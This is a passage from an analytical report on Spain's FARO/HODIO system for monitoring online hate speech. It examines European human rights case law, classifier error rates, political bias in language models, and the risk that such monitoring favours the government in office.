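KIVI does better on categories and human review, and FARO is more open about its method. A safeguard marked "unknown" may still exist, because both bodies may have internal rules. But an internal rule does little to meet the legality requirement if the public cannot find it and nobody outside the body can enforce it.

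The law must set specific time limits for keeping data. In 2024 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court reviewed a police law in Lucerne that allowed the mass recording of number plates and images of car passengers. According to the Council of Europe, the court found the interference disproportionate because the law did not set clear enough limits on collection and storage. A statute for FARO could require that posts that do not match be deleted immediately, that flags a reviewer rejects be deleted within days, and that reported posts be kept for a few months so that their authors can complain.

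A notice to an author should contain the officer's reasons. In a 2024 case about a business subsidy, Greece's highest administrative court required automated decisions to include the key stages of the calculation and the facts used in it. An author whose post is removed needs a similar but shorter explanation that gives the words the officer objected to, the legal category and where to complain.

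The complaints body must also be able to undo what the ministry did. Deleting a label from the ministry's database does not restore a post, so the body should be able to make the ministry tell the platform that its request was wrong. The platform could still keep the post down under its own rules.

Courts are unlikely to audit AI monitoring systems themselves. Warso (2022), in *Human rights requirements for person-based predictive policing*, finds that the Strasbourg Court has been unwilling to examine critically whether new police technologies work. If judges accept a ministry's accuracy figures without testing them, the statute should assign that testing to another body. A data-protection authority could do it if it had technical staff and access to the model.

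### Whether human review is real

A ministry can truthfully state that a person approves every notice even if that person almost never rejects one. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an officer who nearly always follows a classifier's label has not really made the decision. However, the GDPR rule covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and removing one post may not qualify.

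Thompson's experience shows how much weight people can give to an alert. Only 2.1 per cent of the London system's alerts between January and early September 2024 were false, and his was one of them. According to the High Court, the officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes. The officers could compare the alert with the man in front of them, whereas someone reviewing a post may have only the text and the label.

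Low accuracy makes review more important and more tedious. In the passenger case, the Court of Justice noted that staff had rejected at least five in every six automated matches in 2018 and 2019. That reflects badly on the software, but it is good evidence that the reviewers were doing their job. OBERAXE should publish how many posts its staff reject. If they reject hardly any, either FARO is very accurate or nobody is checking properly. An auditor could find out which by secretly adding some clearly lawful posts to the queue and seeing whether staff reject them.

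Even a careful reviewer cannot correct a biased selection, because being right about every person selected does not make the selection fair. A Dutch agency used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Inspectors looked into the selected cases before any penalty was imposed. The Council of Europe reports that a court nevertheless found indirect discrimination, because the system disproportionately selected students from certain backgrounds without enough justification, and that the court refused to admit the resulting evidence.

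The obvious remedy is to have reviewers read unflagged posts, but sampling them at random is very inefficient. In the earlier made-up example with a threshold of 0.6, the system missed 100 prohibited posts among about 989,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer choosing at random would have to read nearly 10,000 posts, on average, to find one of them. Reviewers should find more by reading posts that scored just below the threshold, or posts that users reported but the software did not flag.

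When OBERAXE's staff search for new slang, they see some posts that FARO missed. But they look where they expect to find racism, and their assumptions may match those built into the software. An outside auditor should therefore choose part of the sample.

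## Whether monitoring is necessary in a democratic society

A statute with all of these safeguards would meet only the legality requirement. The government would still have to show that the monitoring pursues an aim listed in the Convention and is necessary to achieve it.

### What the government has to show

For posts that attack migrants, a government would cite two aims, protecting the rights of others and preventing disorder or crime. The Strasbourg Court has accepted both in hate-speech cases, but the aim has to fit what officials do. Removing a post that incites violence can prevent crime. A government would find it much harder to connect crime prevention with removing posts in FARO's wider layer, which OBERAXE considers lawful. "Polarisation", which HODIO will measure, is not itself a listed aim, though a government could argue that divisive posts create a risk of disorder.

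A pressing social need is a problem serious enough to justify limiting speech, and it must require the particular measure used. Proportionality depends on how what the measure achieves compares with the burden on the people it affects, and on whether a milder measure would have worked. The government's reasons must be relevant, meaning they bear on the aim, and sufficient, meaning they are strong enough to justify this much interference. Rising hostility towards Moroccans is a relevant reason for removing a post about Moroccans, but it is not sufficient on its own because it does not explain why that particular post had to be removed.

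Even when the authorities have acted carefully and in good faith, the Strasbourg Court asks whether they relied on "an acceptable assessment of the relevant facts". A ministry that acts on a classifier's labels without knowing how often they are wrong would struggle to show this.

### Hateful comments on a politician's page

Political speech gets the strongest protection because voters need to hear competing arguments, including unpleasant ones, and because governments have a motive to suppress criticism. The European Court of Human Rights is strictest when a state restricts the speech of an opposition politician. Its leading recent judgment on the limits of this protection is the Grand Chamber's *Sanchez v. France* (2023).

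In October 2011 Julien Sanchez, a local councillor for the far-right Front National, was standing for the French parliament. He posted an inoffensive message about a political opponent on his public Facebook page. Two other people added comments that associated Muslims with drug dealing and prostitution in Nîmes, and one comment also referred to the opponent's partner. Its author deleted it within a day, but the other commenter's posts were still there six weeks later. The French courts convicted both commenters, and convicted Sanchez for not promptly deleting their comments. On appeal, his fine was €3,000.

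The Grand Chamber upheld the conviction by thirteen votes to four. It considered the comments clearly unlawful because they equated a whole religious group with criminality. It also repeated that speech can incite hatred without calling for a specific act of violence, for example by insulting or ridiculing part of the population. Sanchez argued that the comments reflected his party's manifesto, which nobody had banned, but the judges thought this irrelevant. A party may propose solutions to problems linked to immigration, but it may not advocate racial discrimination or humiliate people. The judges accepted that language can be livelier during an election campaign, but thought that racist speech does more harm then.

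Two of the dissenters, Judges Ravarani and Bošnjak, did not defend the comments either, but they objected to punishing Sanchez over the comment that its author had quickly deleted.

A Spanish government could rely on this judgment for similar posts. It could also cite the Court's view that states need a fairly broad margin of appreciation on immigration and integration. That view is hard to reconcile with the narrow margin for political speech, because a post about immigration policy is political speech. The best way to do so is to ask whether a post attacks a policy or people. The state should have little room to restrict a post against regularising undocumented migrants, but more room to restrict one that describes all Moroccans as criminals.

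The European Court of Human Rights considers whether the political or social background was tense, whether the words justified violence, hatred or intolerance when read in context, and how likely they were to cause harm. A classifier that processes only the text of a post can't account for how many followers the author has or whether a riot began an hour ago.

*Sanchez* also concerned comments that courts had already examined in criminal proceedings. The judges did not decide whether a ministry may search for such comments. They wrote that some moderation or automatic filtering "would be desirable" to find clearly unlawful comments quickly, but they meant filtering by the platform or the account holder, not by the government.

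### The websites that Russia blocked

In March 2014 Russia's Prosecutor General ordered the blocking of three websites that often criticised the government. Two had written approvingly of protests in support of people on trial over a 2012 demonstration. The third, founded by Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion and opposition politician, had published an image of a pamphlet urging Crimeans not to surrender. The telecoms regulator blocked all three sites in full without saying which pages were unlawful. Kasparov's site replaced the picture it assumed was the problem and asked the regulator to restore access, but got no reply.

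In *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that supporting the defendants was not the same as calling on people to join unlawful protests. The Russian government gave no justification for blocking entire sites, and the judges made the rare finding that the blocking pursued no legitimate aim. They also criticised Russian law for not requiring officials to consider less intrusive means. The sites' owners claimed that the real purpose was to suppress opposition media. The judges called this a matter of "serious concern" but did not decide whether it was true.

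In a case decided the same day, Vladimir Kharitonov's website about electronic publishing had become inaccessible in Russia because it shared an IP address with a collection of stories about cannabis. The case did not involve criticism of the government. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the regulator did not have to check who else used the address, although a common online tool would have listed the other sites. An organisation that intervened in the case calculated that 97 per cent of the 6.5 million internet resources blocked in Russia by June 2017 were collateral damage of this kind. Voorhoof (2020), in *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia, OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*, distinguishes this collateral blocking from blocking a whole site over a single page and from the wholesale blocking of media outlets.

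OBERAXE asks platforms to remove single posts, a far narrower measure. But the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, so repeated notices about one person could lead to a suspension that also blocks that person's lawful posts.

The two judgments correspond to two ways a flagging system can go wrong. A ministry that asks for a post to be removed because it mocks a minister has no legitimate aim, as in *Flavus*. A ministry looking for racist threats has a legitimate aim, but if its software flags a lawful post by mistake, it affects someone who did nothing wrong, as in Kharitonov's case.

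### How many flags would be right

A hypothetical example shows how most of a classifier's flags could be wrong. A ministry scans 10 million posts, of which 0.5 per cent, or 50,000, are unlawful. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of the unlawful posts, or 45,000, but also 5 per cent of the 9,950,000 lawful ones, or 497,500. Only about 8 per cent of the flags are correct. If the classifier flagged only 1 per cent of lawful posts, about 31 per cent of its flags would be correct.

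Let *p* be the share of posts that are unlawful, *r* the share of unlawful posts that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of lawful posts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then:

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* and *r* as above, *f* would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.05 per cent, or one lawful post in 2,000, for nine in ten to be right.

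The base rate, *p*, matters as much as the quality of the software. FARO collects posts using search terms, which should raise the base rate, because posts containing racist slang are more likely to be unlawful than posts chosen at random. A larger share of its flags may therefore be correct than in the example.

Human review would change the figures a great deal. Suppose each reviewer takes 30 seconds per post, wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the lawful posts and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the unlawful ones:

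| | 5% of lawful posts wrongly flagged | 1% of lawful posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Wrong flags | 497,500 | 99,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 31% |
| Reading time | 4,521 hours | 1,204 hours |
| Unlawful posts that reviewers confirm | 40,500 | 40,500 |
| Lawful posts that reviewers confirm | 24,875 | 4,975 |
| Share of confirmed posts that are unlawful | 62% | 89% |

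In the worse case, even fairly careful reviewers would confirm nearly 25,000 lawful posts as unlawful, because they have so many to read. The review would take one person more than two years, and it would not catch the 5,000 unlawful posts that the classifier missed.

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error. A wrong flag that an officer deletes within seconds does the author almost no harm. A wrong label in a file under the author's name does more harm, and a wrongful removal does more still.

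### How classifiers perform on real posts

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate-speech classifiers on 240,000 tweets drawn at random from one day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7 per cent of the tweets were hateful, close to the base rate in the hypothetical example.

Tonneau and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful posts above others across all thresholds, not the share of flags that are correct. The models averaged 87.2 per cent on sentences written to test such systems, 40 per cent on academic collections of posts and 9.4 per cent on the random tweets. In Spanish, Google's Perspective performed best on the random tweets, scoring 34.1 per cent, compared with 96 per cent on the test sentences.

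Many wrongly flagged tweets were rude but not hateful. Others quoted hateful language, as the invented post about the minister and the parasites does. One user, for example, asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". To catch more than 80 per cent of the hateful tweets, people would have had to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets. Reading 1 per cent would have caught only 20 to 40 per cent of them in most of the languages and countries.

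The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much better. But the high scores in Wang and Song's study came from constructed sentences, on which the older models also did well. OBERAXE should therefore test FARO on a random sample of the posts it searches, with lawyers deciding which are unlawful.

*HateDay* gives "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet, but a court might well protect it as crude political abuse.

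*KI4Demokratie* (Garrido Veliz, Schaland and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from a German research project that helps journalists, researchers and policymakers monitor right-wing discourse. In a test on 100 posts, it did better than the *HateDay* average might suggest, but still made many mistakes. Its hate-speech model found 85 per cent of the hateful posts, but only 42 per cent of its flags were right. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found 63 per cent, and 53 per cent of its flags were right. The tool collects posts by keyword, which probably raised the base rate, yet about half the flags were still wrong. The sample was small. The people who labelled it agreed only moderately (about 0.43, where 1 is perfect), so the 5 per cent error rate for reviewers in the hypothetical example may be optimistic.

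#### Disinformation

Disinformation is harder to classify because the text of a post does not show whether it is true. The German project also built a fact-checking prototype that used an older model, GPT-3.5, to pick out a claim, search Google News, summarise the first three results and rate the claim on a five-point scale from false to true. Garrido Veliz and colleagues give accuracy figures for hate speech and sentiment but not for these ratings.

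A current model could search far more thoroughly, but some claims would remain disputed. For example, whether migrants from a certain country commit more crime may depend on the offence, the year and whether the figures adjust for age.

#### Irony and coded language

OBERAXE reported that 33 per cent of the posts it analysed in July 2026 used images, videos, memes or coded language, such as emojis in place of words. One of its examples of irony translates as "the beach is full of cockroaches". This is clearly dehumanising under a video of migrants coming ashore, but on its own it could be a complaint about insects. The percentage covers only posts that FARO found, so it doesn't show how many coded posts the system missed.

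#### Dialects and target groups

Results also vary between countries that share a language. On Nigerian tweets, a classifier made for Nigeria scored 30.9 per cent and Perspective 8.6 per cent, though part of this gap may arise because the Nigerian classifier used much the same definition of hate as the test. In Spanish, likewise, "negrito" can be an affectionate nickname in much of Latin America and an insult elsewhere. A classifier trained only on usage in Spain might flag friendly messages between Latin Americans, one of the groups FARO is supposed to protect.

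Wang and Song found that two of their models were weak at detecting attacks against women, and *HateDay* found the same weakness on real tweets. Among the hateful tweets that the best model missed, attacks based on gender were over-represented in seven of the twelve *HateDay* samples, and attacks based on politics in ten.

### Whether classifiers lean to one side

Several studies have found political leanings in language models, though not always in tasks like FARO's. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes. The models leaned left or towards the centre and were biased against right-wing conservative parties. This does not show that the models would misclassify a conservative's post.

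Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested a task closer to labelling posts. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and had seven models classify the sentiment towards each politician. The labels for the same sentence changed with the name, in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones. Larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the real names with invented ones partly corrected the bias. A ministry could do the same before it scores posts, although the software might then miss irony that depends on who the politician is.

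The instructions given to a model can also introduce a political leaning. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models adopt invented personas with extreme political views and then classify posts as hateful or not. One of the models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, labelled 31.5 per cent of the posts as hate speech with authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7 per cent with libertarian left-wing ones. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 78.9 and 77.9 per cent respectively.

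An accuracy test alone would therefore have missed the difference. On posts attacking political groups, personas also tended to defend their own side and play down the harm of attacks on the other. These effects came from deliberate role-play, so they are not evidence of the models' default behavior, but they show that someone could bias a classifier with a short persona description. This is another reason to publish the instruction.

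A ministry should also compare error rates across the political spectrum, not just the number of flags. If supporters of one party write more posts that attack migrants, even a fair classifier will flag them more often. A classifier is biased if it flags their lawful posts more often than similar lawful posts by supporters of other parties.

### Filters that cannot tell lawful from unlawful content

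The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms liable for users' uploads that infringe copyright unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to prevent them. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul this rule, arguing that platforms would have to filter uploads automatically and would block lawful ones.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the rule limited freedom of expression, and held the EU legislature responsible for that limit even though private platforms would run the filters. The Court repeated that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression, and that the need for safeguards is greater when an automated process causes the interference.

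But Poland lost because the directive contained enough safeguards. Platforms may not block lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies, and they cannot be required to judge for themselves whether an upload is lawful. Copyright holders must supply the relevant information and justify their requests. Users can complain, a person must review the decision to block, and users can still go to court.

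The judgment concerned copyright, so it applies to FARO only by analogy. But copyright is easier to filter, because a filter can compare an upload with the original song, while a sarcastic post about migrants has no original to compare it with. A Spanish law requiring platforms to remove whatever FARO labelled would very probably fail this test. OBERAXE's present practice is much easier to defend because a person reads each post before sending a notice.

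### The case for monitoring

Hate speech can cause serious harm. In *Sanchez*, the Strasbourg Court cited a report by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, which said that hate speech in France had led to racist violence. Hateful posts can also drive their targets out of public debate, so removing them may protect the targets' freedom of expression. A government could also argue that police can use a sudden rise in hostile posts, like the one during the attacks on migrants in Torre Pacheco, as a warning of trouble.

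States also have duties to the people such posts attack. The UN's main treaty on civil and political rights requires them to outlaw advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In *Beizaras and Levickas v Lithuania* (2020), two men had posted a photograph of themselves kissing and received hundreds of hateful comments, some calling for violence. Prosecutors refused to investigate, and the Strasbourg Court found that this breached the Convention because it discriminated against the men in the protection of their private life.

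These duties do not extend to everything FARO labels. In a 2012 report that *Sanchez* quotes, a UN expert on freedom of expression distinguished three kinds of speech: the most serious incitement, which may justify criminal penalties; speech that may justify a civil remedy; and speech that offends against tolerance or civility but justifies neither. Much of FARO's wider layer seems to belong in the last category. The Lithuanian prosecutors had failed to act on comments that somebody had reported to them, and the judgment did not require them to search the internet for more.

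The volume of posts is a better argument for searching. People posted about 375 million tweets on the day *HateDay* covers, and no ministry could read even a small part of them. Without software, officials would see mainly what people reported, and some victims don't report abuse because they are afraid or expect nothing to happen.

Foreign manipulation is a real danger too. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after its first round. Intelligence documents had described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. National security is a listed aim, but the accounts' behaviour is usually what reveals such a campaign, for example when they post the same message at the same moment. The messages themselves may express opinions that many citizens sincerely hold. The danger therefore justifies looking for coordinated accounts more than it justifies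 labelling opinions.

### Milder ways to pursue the same aims

A state does not have to choose a milder measure that works less well. The Court of Justice accepted that Poland's alternative would have restricted speech less, but rejected it as less effective at protecting copyright. Whether an alternative to FARO is good enough therefore depends on what OBERAXE is trying to achieve.

If the aim is to measure racism, estimating its extent from a random sample would probably work better than storing labelled posts. In the hypothetical example, the classifier flagged 542,500 posts. If reviewers read 2,000 of them, chosen at random, the ministry could estimate that about 45,000 were unlawful, give or take 6,600. At 30 seconds per post, this would take about 17 hours. A second sample, drawn from the unflagged posts, would help estimate how many unlawful posts the software missed. The ministry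 could then delete the posts and publish a much more accurate figure than the number flagged.

User reports let the public choose which posts to flag, without any government search. But platforms often ignore these reports, as OBERAXE found when it reported posts as an ordinary user, so the government could argue that its priority channel is necessary. A regulator could instead make platforms handle everyone's reports of illegal content properly, as the Digital Services Act requires. That would help more victims and would not let a ministry choose which posts get attention.

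Court orders protect authors best because an independent judge decides whether a post is unlawful. They are slow, so they suit a lasting campaign against a named person better than a call to attack a migrant centre tonight. But one order can cover many posts. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found unlawful, as well as posts with essentially the same message, provided Facebook doesn't have to assess their wording independently.

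Counter-speech is the mildest option. Tonneau and colleagues cite research in which answering hateful posts, or prompting people to reconsider before they post, reduced hate speech. A minister can rebut a false claim about migrants without removing anything. Counter-speech will not stop a determined person from threatening someone, but it is the obvious response to the lawful posts in FARO's wider layer.

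### Measuring, storing and asking for removal

Measuring hate speech is the easiest part of FARO to justify, because there is a real need for it and a count that identifies nobody harms authors very little. OBERAXE can reasonably measure lawful narratives too, as a university might, if it reports them separately from unlawful speech. It should also delete the posts and account names after counting. Following chosen profiles is harder to justify for this purpose, because a sample selected by officials is a poorer measure of public opinion than a random one.

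Storing labelled posts that can be traced to their authors is much harder to justify. OBERAXE needs such a record when it reports a post, so that the author can complain and a court can check the decision. An open criminal investigation may also require one. There seems to be no pressing need to keep identifiable records of other posts, least of all those expressing lawful political opinions. A possible future use, such as retraining the software, would be a weak reason to keep them, since the ministry could retrain it on a smaller set of posts rewritten to protect their authors.

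Whether a removal request is necessary depends on the post. Asking a platform to take down a credible threat or a call for imminent violence is probably necessary, provided an officer has read it in context and recorded the reasons. But incitement to violence made up only 4 per cent of the content in OBERAXE's July bulletin. Other posts may still be unlawful, as *Sanchez* confirms, but for these a prosecutor, a court or an independent trusted flagger under the Digital Services Act would usually be a better route than a ministry. The notice should explain why the post is illegal clearly enough for the platform to recognise this without a detailed legal analysis, a standard the Court of Justice has set for copyright notices.

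A ministry's request to remove a lawful post because it breaks a platform's rules will rarely be necessary. The platform can enforce its own rules, other users can report the post, and the ministry can reply to it. The Council of Europe's member states recommended in 2016 that state requests to remove internet content should meet the conditions of Article 10. The recommendation, which is not binding, makes no exception for requests that a platform is free to refuse.

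If the post belongs to an opposition candidate in an election campaign and contains no immediate threat, the government should go to court.

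## How monitoring can favour the government in office

A monitoring system can help the party in power even if a court would uphold every removal, for example if it monitors opposition supporters much more closely than the party's own supporters. This can happen without officials intending it.

### How an advantage could arise

Ministers can gain an advantage by choosing which categories of speech the software searches for. If it searches for contempt towards migrants but not towards farmers or the police, that choice largely decides whose supporters it finds. An email in which a minister asked for a new category to catch a rival's slogan would show that the advantage was deliberate. A deliberate advantage would be much less likely if an outside body had written the categories before the political dispute started.

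Monitoring that uses neutral categories can still pick out mostly critics of current policy. For example, people who dislike a generous migration policy are more likely to insult migrants than people who like it, so a high share of critics does not prove bias. Researchers could test for bias by reversing the political side of a sentence and checking whether the label changes.

Removing a post does more damage in the last week of a campaign than in a quiet month. Removal requests look political if officials send more of them before an election without a matching rise in unlawful posts, but not if the number stays level or rises only with threats of violence.

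Monitoring may also let a government learn of support for its opponents before they do. A ministry that scans thousands of posts a day could notice that a rival's complaint about rents is spreading in Valencia and prepare an answer before the rival's next poll. Finding unpublished figures in the hands of ministers' campaign advisers would confirm that the government had this advantage, while access logs showing that only analysts had opened the data would count against it. The advantage may be small, because parties can buy similar analysis from private companies.

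Monitoring can lead one political side to censor itself more than the other. If only opposition supporters expect officials to flag their posts, they may write less even though nobody removes anything. Researchers could compare how much each side posted before and after the government announced the system. A similar change on both sides would be evidence against this uneven effect. Self-censorship could also help the other side of the debate, since migrants who face less abuse may speak more.

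The next government inherits the monitoring tool, so the tool helps whoever wins the election. If a new minister redirected the searches, that would confirm this danger. A statute requiring parliament's consent for any such change would remove most of the danger.

### Posts about the Spanish government's own policy

In April 2026 the Spanish cabinet approved an extraordinary regularisation, which lets many undocumented migrants already living in Spain apply for legal status. Elma Saiz, the minister for inclusion and migration, called it one of the great milestones of the parliamentary term (La Moncloa, 2026). OBERAXE, which counts hateful posts about the policy, answers to the Secretary of State for Migration in Saiz's ministry, which wrote the policy.

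The regularisation soon appeared in FARO's figures. The Ministry of Inclusion's *Cerca del 60% de los contenidos analizados por OBERAXE presentan una visión* (2026) named it among the main subjects of hate speech in February. In March, "public policies" prompted too few posts for OBERAXE to highlight, but in April, as the regularisation process began, the share of posts they prompted reached 24 per cent, according to the ministry's *El 85% de los mensajes de odio en redes sociales* (2026).

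People angry about a government policy are well represented in the material, but many of the posts attack people as well as the policy. One of OBERAXE's July examples translates as "the scum they are regularising". Other posts may have spread falsehoods. *Desactivando narrativas contra la regularización* (2026) lists false claims about the policy, including that a certificate of vulnerability entitles its holder to Spain's minimum income benefit. Foreigners need legal residence to receive that benefit.

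Posts about expulsion are harder cases. In April, 30 per cent of the posts fell into the category "incites expulsion". Vox, a party to the right of the main opposition, campaigns for large-scale deportations. A demand that the state deport people with no right to stay is an ordinary political position, while a demand that all Moroccans leave attacks people for their origin. OBERAXE's criteria for its strict layer should separate the two, but without a published sample, outsiders cannot check whether the software does so.

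The choice of categories does not always follow the government's interests. Serra (2026) points out in *HODIO launch does not name catalanophobia category* that the official description of HODIO does not mention hatred of Catalans. Prime Minister Sánchez depended on Catalan parties' votes to take office, so a purely partisan designer would probably have included that category. A simpler explanation is that an observatory on racism and xenophobia built the tool around its existing work.

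The ministry also controls how the public hears about the results. Orain's *Social media was filled with hate messages and calls for violence* (2025) shows Saiz discussing OBERAXE's special report on Torre Pacheco with the press two days after the period the report covered. A minister may comment on official figures, but statistics offices usually publish politically sensitive ones themselves, on dates they fix in advance.

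### Crises and the electoral calendar

Detections rise sharply in a crisis. Jordán (2026) reports in *Los mensajes de odio en redes se triplicaron por tres en julio* that FARO detected 9,590 posts in two days at the end of July 2026, when thousands of people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta. That was a sixth of the month's total. Those two days account for only about two fifths of July's increase, although the ministry attributed the increase to them. The football World Cup probably explains much of the rest.

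The election had a weaker effect. Detections fell by a third in October, when the election announcement was one of the triggers. La Región's *Los mensajes de odio en redes sociales caen un 33% en octubre* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to declining attention to Ceuta. If FARO had been tuned to catch opposition supporters before the vote, the total would probably have risen, although a fall in one kind of post could hide a rise in another.

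Removals cannot follow detections very closely, because OBERAXE plans to review a sample of the same size each month, subject to staff and technical changes. Its *Boletín mensual de monitorización del discurso de odio* (2026) recorded 31,003 detections in May, and the number had risen by 85 per cent by July. If the sample in July was still about 290 posts and staff reported all of them, removals rose only from about 190 to about 200.

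Even if the sample stayed the same size, it could still lean to one side before an election. FARO already gives each post an event label, so OBERAXE could publish how many of the posts it reported each week were labelled "elections" or "government action". A sudden increase before the vote would need an explanation.

The release of the October bulletin twelve days before the election also looks less suspicious given that OBERAXE published its figures for May, June and July in the second half of the following month too. But even on its usual timetable, a ministry that tells voters during a campaign that the election has set off hate messages is taking part in the campaign to some extent. The prime minister had already called hatred the "main electoral asset" of some of his rivals.

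### The Spanish government's defence and its critics

Prime Minister Sánchez's main argument for HODIO, reported by La Moncloa, is that hatred "ceases to be invisible" once somebody measures it. He also cited a 41 per cent rise in hate crimes over ten years, though recorded crimes can rise because more victims go to the police. The government can also defend FARO by saying that it reads only public posts, that staff check every notice and that platforms can refuse.

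In *Spain's New "HODIO" Speech Monitor Is the Latest Assault on Free Expression*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, McCarthy (2026) argues that words like "polarisation" will in practice mean conservative views on immigration and national identity, and that platforms will then suppress those views, which will tilt elections. The European Conservative's *Spain Introduces HODIO To Monitor Social Media Content* (2026) objects that the government has not disclosed its criteria, and recalls that during the pandemic the Civil Guard, a national police force, monitored what people wrote about the government.

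In April 2020 a general in Spain's Civil Guard told a televised press conference that the force was working to minimise the climate of opposition to the government's handling of the Covid-19 crisis. The interior minister called the remark a slip, but taken literally it described monitoring for the government's benefit.

Neither article counts posts by party, and both describe HODIO in March as if it already worked. Europa Press' *El Gobierno realiza estudios de viabilidad y busca talento para el diseño* (2026) reports that it was still at an early stage three months later. On 27 October, about a month before the election, the ministry awarded Sentisis Analytics a contract worth €1,969,880 to maintain FARO and build HODIO on top of it. *Sánchez adjudica antes de las elecciones dos millones a dedo* (Puga, 2026), published by an outlet very critical of Sánchez, reports that there was no competitive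 tender.

The ministry's document justifying the contract supports the critics' case better than their articles do. The passages Puga quotes describe "active and systematic surveillance" of the digital world to combat the spread of "harmful narratives". A government that only wanted to measure hatred would not need to combat narratives, and "harmful" is no clearer than "polarisation".

Nobody seems to have measured whether FARO affects one party more than another. A study would need the posts that FARO flagged and OBERAXE reported, a comparable set that they left alone, and an estimate of each author's politics. To find an effect on votes, it would also need to compare similar voters who had and had not seen the removed posts. With a couple of hundred removals a month across five platforms, any direct effect on a national election is probably too small to detect. Self-censorship could have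 a larger effect, but nobody has measured that either.

### The next Spanish government

The conservative People's Party won the election of 29 November 2026 and has an absolute majority together with Vox, as Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026) reports. EcoAvant's *Resultado de las elecciones del 29N 2026 en mapas y gráficos* (2026) lists 133 seats for the People's Party, 116 for Sánchez's Socialists and 52 for Vox, which gained seats. Vox might have done better or worse without FARO, so its gains do not prove that monitoring had no effect on the party.

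In early December Sánchez's government was still in office as a caretaker. If the People's Party forms the next government, it will inherit FARO, the list of watched profiles, any stored labels and a supplier with a new contract. It could close the system, or keep the software and change what is monitored, because OBERAXE's categories are in a note that the ministry can revise without asking parliament. The new government could add insults to the police as a category and watch the profiles of migrants' rights groups.

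Supporters of FARO who trust the outgoing ministry therefore have a good reason to want legal limits on the system now. Vox supporters do too, because they may be content with how the next minister uses it but cannot choose the minister after that.

### Critics of pandemic policy in Britain

In January 2023 Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, a report on British government units that monitored online discussion of the pandemic. Some of its evidence came from people who had asked the government for the data it held on them. The records included criticism by David Davis, a Conservative member of parliament who had questioned the modelling behind predictions of mass deaths, and by Peter Hitchens, a newspaper columnist who opposed lockdowns. The units included the Counter Disinformation Unit and the Cabinet Office's Rapid Response Unit. A former soldier also said the army's 77th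 Brigade had monitored posts by people in Britain.

The government replied that the units had used public material to study trends in disinformation, and that they had not targeted individuals or done anything that could affect people's ability to debate freely.

The records show that units whose job was to find falsehoods also kept opinions about policy on file. Davis was questioning a forecast, which is a normal part of politics. But press offices have always collected what critics write, and an entry in a file does not show that officials asked a platform to remove anything. The official reply is hard to check because the government has not published a full log of the posts it referred.

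The case fits some of the mechanisms better than others. The category "disinformation" stretched to include criticism, and ministers' offices could learn what critics were writing. However, Davis belonged to the governing party, and no general election was near. The monitoring seems to have favoured the ministers who made pandemic policy over their critics, including those in their own party, more than it favoured one party over another.

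### Automated searches for "extremist" posts in Russia

The same techniques can lead to criminal charges for speech when the law is broad and the courts offer little protection, as in Russia. *AI vigilantes fuel censorship fears in Russian cyberspace* (Bacchi, 2021) describes software from SEUSLAB, a company in Perm that has supplied police in dozens of regions since 2017. The company's director said the software could process a billion pages and chats a day. Court documents show that police used it in 2019 to bring extremism charges against a woman over a blasphemous post.

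Agora, a Russian human rights group, counted more than 22,000 administrative cases over online content between 2017 and late 2021, including cases for sharing extremist material or displaying banned symbols. Nearly 7,000 came in 2021. An Agora lawyer believed that an automated system had produced many of the fines on journalists and bloggers, because the notices used identical wording. An officer using a template could also produce identical wording, so it is unclear how many of the posts were found by software.

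The choice of what to classify as extremist mattered more than the software. In June 2021 a Moscow court declared the organisations of Alexei Navalny, the leading opposition politician, extremist. A new law barred people involved in such organisations from standing for office, and a parliamentary election followed in September. Software that searched for extremism could then find opposition supporters without any change to its code. Bacchi reports that people got into trouble over posts linked to Navalny's groups.

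The Russian example is also evidence that monitoring informs the government. SEUSLAB's director said that the authorities used the product to "assess social tensions" and adjust their actions. In 2023 the communications regulator added Oculus, a system that searches images and videos for banned material, including calls to join illegal gatherings.

The evidence of self-censorship is limited to individual accounts. The head of an internet privacy group said he sometimes preferred to remain silent. A saxophonist whom prosecutors had charged over posts about war commemorations stopped posting for a while, then went back to posting as before. These accounts come from government critics, so they do not show how supporters behaved.

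Spain has independent courts and a competitive press, and OBERAXE does not fine anyone. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a legal definition a government can stretch to include its opponents is more dangerous than a powerful search tool, so the definition is the part of the system to protect most carefully.

### AI and unrest in China

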